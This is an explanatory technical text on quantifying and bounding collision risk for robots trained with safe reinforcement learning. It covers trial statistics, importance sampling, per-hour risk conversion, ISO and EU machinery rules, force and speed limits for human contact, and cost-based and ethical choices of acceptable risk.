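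*Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 simulated trials in which two four-legged robots carried a load through a gate 1.5 m wide. They reached their goal every time without a collision. This shows with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below 9.5%. A system with a true collision rate of 9.5% would complete 30 trials without a collision about one time in 20.

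The 30 trials are enough for some of the paper's comparisons. Two methods without an explicit safety constraint collided in 25 and 27 trials, which is clearly worse. A simpler version that divided the safety budget equally between the robots collided twice, and a difference between zero and two collisions could easily be chance. But that version reached the goal in only 53% of trials, so dividing the budget unequally improved task performance. Each trial lasted at most 35 seconds of simulated time, so testing a limit of 1% with 299 trials would have taken little computation.

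Trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions in the claim. Thirty passes through one gate with one trained policy are weak evidence about other gates, or about how the training method would do if repeated. In the earlier cart experiment, the number of mistakes depended mostly on how well the pre-training had gone. For a claim about the method, each complete training run is a single trial. Three training runs without a collision would show only that fewer than 63% of such runs include one. Confirming a 5% limit would take 59 collision-free runs, or almost 90 hours for a robot that trains for 1.5 hours like the Minitaur.

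### Counting failures while the policy changes

The formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of collision. A learning robot changes its policy, so each episode may have a different probability. If the robot completes 299 episodes without a collision, the result still supports a limit of 1%, but only for the average of all the policies it used. The latest policy could be much worse. If the policy last changed ten episodes ago, only those ten are evidence about it, and ten episodes without a collision support a limit no lower than 26%.

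People also often overestimate a final policy's risk by counting failures from training. The simulated humanoids fell hundreds of times before they could walk and hardly ever afterwards, so their total number of falls greatly overstates the risk of the final policy. The total is still the right number for an owner who has to pay for repairs during training.

To measure a single policy's failure rate, an engineer has to stop the learning and test the policy on new trials. Choosing the version with the fewest collisions during training and reporting that same count would favour lucky versions. The frozen policy usually runs without exploratory noise, in which case the test doesn't measure how safe it would be to resume training.

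### Getting by with fewer trials

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate a failure rate by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate. Suppose a robot passes a wall 37.2 cm away, and random pushes move it sideways by a Gaussian-distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The robot hits the wall about once in 10,000 passes, so an ordinary simulation would need about a million passes to estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

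The engineer can instead shift the average push by 37.2 cm towards the wall, so that half of the simulated passes end in a collision. The estimated collision rate is then:

(1/N)·Σ I_i·p(z_i)/q(z_i)

N is the number of simulations, I_i is 1 if simulation i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, p is the real probability density of the push, and q is its density in the shifted simulation. A push that just reaches the wall is about 1,000 times as common in the shifted simulation as in reality, so each collision it causes counts as a thousandth of a collision. About 420 shifted simulations give the same accuracy as a million ordinary ones.

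The correction requires knowing the real distribution p. If the standard deviation is actually 12 cm, the true collision rate is nearly ten times the estimate, no matter how many simulations the engineer runs. The method can also miss a type of failure. If the robot sometimes slips into a shelf on its other side, the shifted simulation will almost never produce that collision, so the estimate will omit it and still look precise. With many sources of uncertainty, it is hard to find a q that covers every way to fail without giving a few simulations enormous weights.

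On hardware, an engineer can't reweight the pushes, but can stage a dangerous situation and multiply the failure rate by how often the situation occurs. In the Go2 trials, the robot collided in two of ten encounters with a crossing pedestrian. If such an encounter happened on one trip in 100, it would cause a collision on about 0.2% of trips. With only ten staged encounters, the 95% range is about 0.03% to 0.6%, even if the one-in-100 figure is exact.

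## Which risk levels are acceptable for a physical robot

A collision on 0.2% of trips might be acceptable for a light plastic robot in an empty laboratory, but not for a heavy one in a hospital corridor. The experiments described so far mostly used risk levels between 0.01 and 0.2, usually 0.05 or 0.1. Researchers used these numbers as test settings and seldom derived them from the damage a collision would do. Ono and colleagues came closest with their small aircraft, whose passengers accept a risk of 0.001%, but that figure only illustrates how their planner works.

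Researchers have good reasons to use a risk level such as 0.05 in experiments. They can check a 5% limit with about a hundred trials, and a much lower level could widen the safety margin until the robot has no permitted path. But these reasons don't show that a robot's owner should accept that level of risk.

### From episodes to hours

Safety engineers usually state failure rates per hour. A robot that runs 10-second episodes completes 360 of them in an hour of motion, so δ = 0.05 allows violations in an average of 18 episodes per hour. The table shows the δ required for lower rates that an owner might find more acceptable.

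| Expected violations | Risk level δ for each 10-second episode |
|---|---|
| 18 per hour | 0.05 |
| 1 per hour | 0.0028 |
| 1 per 8-hour day | 0.00035 |
| 1 per 2,000-hour working year | 0.0000014 |

Confirming the last level with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 hours of motion without a violation.

The length of the episode matters as much as δ. If an episode lasts 10 minutes, δ = 0.05 allows 0.3 violations per hour. Observed rates can be converted the same way. The thruster robot's simulated runs lasted 40 seconds, so its collision rates after fifteen rounds of learning convert to 3.4 per hour when it saved fuel and 9.6 per hour when it sought information.

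### What robot standards and laws require

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, specifies safety requirements rather than an allowed number of collisions. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself and sets requirements for functions such as emergency stops, speed monitoring and limits on stopping distance. It also introduces two classes of robot and a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. Part 2 covers the complete installation.

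The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be safe to share with people. The same arm may be harmless holding a sponge and dangerous holding a knife. The standard also assumes that the workplace is closed to the public and that everyone near the robot is a working adult. Its scope statement, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service, consumer, medical and space robots, which include many of the robots that researchers want to train.

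ISO standards are voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is binding law that applies from 20 January 2027. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury or damage to health, so a broken gripper alone does not count as a risk. The regulation sets no permitted collision probability. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures against the remaining risks, and only then rely on warnings and training.

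Several of its rules apply directly to robots that learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation, explicitly including during the machine's "learning phase". A machine whose behaviour evolves must also stay within its defined task and movement space. Some exploration methods, like the one used on the small off-road car, widen their own limits as confidence grows. Under these rules, a comparable machine could widen its limits only within an outer boundary that its manufacturer had already assessed.

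The regulation is stricter when the learned component is responsible for safety. It puts safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in a high-risk category. High-risk products need a third-party assessment, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025), a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. A safety filter that keeps learning could therefore face a harder approval process than a learned policy that relies on a conventional stop for safety.

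These rules may not apply in laboratories, because the regulation excludes machines "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A robot arm bought from a catalogue doesn't obviously fit that description, even if a university uses it only for research.

In 2026 the EU also removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act, through the Digital Omnibus amendment. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), trade union officials object that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation's rules on learning fill part of the gap, but they don't replace the AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data.

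Robots that must balance actively have no dedicated safety standard yet. In its proposal for one, ISO explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and that the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. Cutting the power makes most robot arms safer, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone.

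The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It is at the committee draft stage, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Work officially began in May 2025, and ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) gives a target publication date of about May 2028. Until then, engineers who train a humanoid on hardware have to assemble their own requirements from standards written for other machines.

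### Why a failure band is not a collision probability

One widely used standard, ISO 13849-1, does give hourly rates of dangerous failure. It covers the parts of a control system that carry out a *safety function*, such as stopping a robot when someone opens a gate, and uses these rates to sort safety functions into five performance levels. The table shows the band for each level, as listed in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, with the equivalent average time between dangerous failures.

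| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how a designer finds the required level. The designer asks whether the injury would normally heal, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. Exposure counts as frequent or long if it occurs more than once every 15 minutes or for more than a twentieth of the operating time.

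| Injury | Rare exposure, avoidable | Rare exposure, hardly avoidable | Frequent exposure, avoidable | Frequent exposure, hardly avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | a | b | b | c |
| Serious | c | d | d | e |

Increasing the severity of injury from slight to serious raises the requirement by two levels, while greater exposure and lower avoidability each raise it by one.

The designer then adds up the failure rates of all the components the function needs. Suppose a gate switch and a logic unit each fail dangerously 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and each motor drive 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A function that must stop two drives has a total of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and reaches level d. With five drives, the total rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the function reaches only level c. DGUV therefore recommends counting only the drives that could endanger a person at that gate.

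None of these figures is a collision rate. A learning arm might hit its fixtures 18 times per hour inside a locked cell whose gate function fails 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Both numbers can be correct for the same robot, and their ratio has no useful meaning. A gate function failure hurts nobody if no one opens the gate, and someone may still get hurt when the function works perfectly but the robot takes too long to stop.

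The hourly figure also covers only random hardware failures. The standard handles design and software faults separately, by requiring measures to avoid and control them. A dynamics model that underestimates how far a robot slides is closer to a design fault, so adding up component failure rates doesn't account for it. The latest edition has no specific requirements for software that uses AI, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). An engineer therefore can't use the standard to convert a safety critic's threshold into a performance level.

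### Probability limits in aviation and spaceflight

Aircraft certification sets lower probability limits for more severe failures. In US and European guidance for large aircraft, a system failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours on average. The limit is once in 10 million hours for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for failures that significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload.

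Regulators derived the strictest of these limits from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures of aircraft systems, which left one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them. The figure of 100 was a rough guess, but anyone who disagrees with it can substitute another and recalculate the limit, which isn't possible for a δ of 0.05 chosen by convention.

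Many satellite operators consider a manoeuvre when the calculated probability of collision in any single close approach exceeds about 1 in 10,000, a limit 500 times stricter than 0.05. A manoeuvre uses fuel and interrupts the satellite's work, so operators don't want to make one for every remote possibility, but a collision can destroy the satellite and scatter debris that endangers others. The limit applies only to the calculated probability, which poor tracking data can make misleadingly low.

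### Limiting how hard a robot can hit

A light touch, a broken gripper and an injured person should each have a different δ. An owner might accept a touch in one episode out of ten and a broken gripper in one out of a thousand, but would want injuries to be far rarer. Using CVaR instead would require measuring bruises and broken grippers on a single scale.

For contact with people, robot standards limit force and pressure instead. ISO first published these limits in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and most of its requirements moved into Part 2 of ISO 10218 in 2025. The 2016 limits depend on the part of the body and come mainly from tests of when pressure starts to hurt healthy adults. If the robot traps someone against a surface, it may press with up to 140 N on the hand or chest and 65 N on the face. A brief impact may reach twice that force on the hand or chest, but the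 higher limit doesn't apply to the face.

Pressure has its own limits because the shape of the contact surface affects how concentrated the force is. A push of 100 N is within the force limit for the chest, but if it acts through a corner of half a square centimetre, the pressure is 200 N/cm², well above the limit of 120 N/cm² for the breastbone.

Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit. The specification treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact:

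v = F/√(μ·k), where μ = 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_R is the robot's moving mass and m_H is the effective mass of the body part. The hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg, and the chest has 25 N/mm and 40 kg. A robot with 10 kg of moving mass may hit a hand at up to 1.4 m/s and a chest at up to 0.63 m/s. Reducing the moving mass to 5 kg would raise the chest limit to 0.84 m/s.

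During learning, a speed limit enforced by separate, reliable hardware has an advantage over a chance constraint because it holds even when the dynamics model is wrong about where the robot will go. It also affects every collision, including kinds nobody thought to simulate. The pain thresholds are less certain for children or frail people, and ISO has a working group on biomechanical data for human-robot contact.

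Another approach is to stop the robot before anyone reaches it. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 s to react to a person and another 0.3 s to brake. It travels 10 cm before braking and 15 cm while braking, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm in the same 0.4 s. The robot must therefore start to react when the person is at least 89 cm away, plus an allowance for sensor error. This calculation assumes the worst case for both movements, so it doesn't require a probability distribution or a choice of ε.

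Padding and cheap parts also reduce the cost of property damage from each fall or collision, while leaving its probability much the same. The replaceable hull of the drone that learned by crashing, the foam mattress under the Minitaur and the second robot that supports a learning humanoid all work this way.

### When the task requires contact

A robot that avoids all contact will fail at some tasks. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a contact-rich task as one that needs sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. Inserting a peg, grinding a surface and massaging a person qualify, but avoiding obstacles does not, because the robot can succeed without touching anything.

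A collision rate tells an engineer little about such a task. Zhang and colleagues instead describe safety as limits on force over time, including its size, how fast it changes and the total push it delivers. They also allow different limits for different surfaces or stages of the task. A robot that handles a cable might have to keep below 5 N, for example. As a chance constraint for a whole episode, a force limit reads:

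Pr(force at step t ≤ F_max for every t = 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose a robot presses on a surface with a combined stiffness of 50 N/mm, and its position error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. The force then has a standard deviation of 10 N. To keep the probability of exceeding the force limit to ε = 0.01, the robot must aim for a force 23 N below the limit. This safety margin is impossible if the limit is 5 N. A softer gripper that reduces the stiffness to 5 N/mm shrinks the margin to 2.3 N, so the robot can do the job with the same position sensor and the same ε.

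First contact is harder to handle because the equations of motion change abruptly when a robot goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking or sliding. A single smooth safety function often stops being valid as a result, and a Gaussian error with one value of σ describes the change poorly. Engineers commonly slow the robot down just before contact, which limits the impact even if the predicted contact time is wrong.

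### Choosing a level by cost

Where only property is at stake, an owner can choose the risk level by comparing costs. Suppose that a stricter level makes a robot learn more slowly, as in the table, and that each episode costs $5 in staff time and wear. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the robot collides at exactly the specified rate.

| Risk level per episode | Episodes needed | Expected collisions | Total cost at $50 per collision | Total cost at $5,000 per collision |
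|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 20 | $11,000 | $110,000 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | $6,000 | $204,000 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | $7,500 | $502,500 |

Of the three risk levels, 0.2 is cheapest if a collision costs less than $25, 0.05 if it costs between $25 and $300, and 0.01 if it costs more than $300. Reducing the risk level from 0.05 to 0.01 only halves the number of collisions, because the robot has to train for longer at the stricter level.

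The result is sensitive to the assumed collision rates. If the robot collides four times as often as specified at every level, the two switching points fall to about $6 and $75. An owner whose collisions cost $100 should then choose a risk level of 0.01 instead of 0.05.

The conclusion reverses if the collision rate does not depend on δ. Lew and colleagues found that changing δ from 0.1 to 0.5 had only a weak effect on collisions. If the robot in this example collided in 4% of episodes at every level, 0.2 would always be the cheapest, because stricter levels need more episodes and would therefore cause more collisions. An owner needs measured collision rates at several levels before trusting this kind of calculation.

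Expected cost is also the wrong measure for a robot that nobody can replace, such as a single Mars rover, because its owner would care about the probability of losing it at all. Even at a level of 0.01, a robot would almost certainly collide at least once in 2,000 episodes, so the rover's owner would need a level far below any of the three.

### Risks to other people

The same arithmetic could include injuries. Suppose one collision in 1,000 injures a bystander, and the owner values an injury at $1 million. Injuries then add $1,000 to the average cost of a collision, and the calculation gives a risk level of 0.01. An owner who chooses that level accepts 20 collisions and a 2% chance of an injury to train the robot.

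Many people would object that an owner has no right to make this trade, because the owner gets the trained robot and bystanders get only a risk they never agreed to. Exploration strengthens the objection because the robot deliberately chooses motions with uncertain results to gain information that its owner wants. Any robot near people imposes some risk, so its owner is trading safety against money whether or not anyone writes down a figure. A defender of pricing can answer with this point, but it doesn't show that the owner's figure should determine how much risk is acceptable.

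As a compromise, British safety law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the expected injuries are valued at $20,000 and a $30,000 fence would prevent them. The fence would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but the employer would probably still have to build it, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

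This principle still weighs costs against injuries, so regulators also set an upper limit on risk that cannot be exceeded to save money. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets this limit at roughly a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. For someone who spends 2,000 hours a year near a robot, the stricter limit equals a 5 × 10⁻⁸ risk of death per hour. If the robot hit that person 18 times per hour, meeting this limit would require fewer than one in 360 million collisions to be fatal. No test of a learning robot could establish that, so the protection has to come from barriers and limits on force.

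Consent answers part of the objection. A researcher who understands the robot and can leave the room is in a different position from a visitor who walks past the door. But employees may feel unable to refuse, and nobody can give informed consent to a risk that the engineers have estimated badly. The Machinery Regulation, which covers machines generally, puts informing users last among its protective steps. Consenting to contact is also different from consenting to a probability of injury. According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), a proposed Chinese standard would require users of humanoid robots to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance, but this confirmation would not tell them how often the robot might hurt them by accident.

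Setting separate limits for people and property is the most practical answer. The owner can choose δ for broken grippers by cost, while a fence, a speed limit or a separate stop function protects people at a level the learning algorithm cannot change. This works well in a locked cell but is harder in a corridor or a home, where the robot has to learn among the people it might hit. There, a robot slow and light enough to keep impacts below the pain limits can safely make mistakes that a faster or heavier one cannot, but it may be too slow or too weak for the job.
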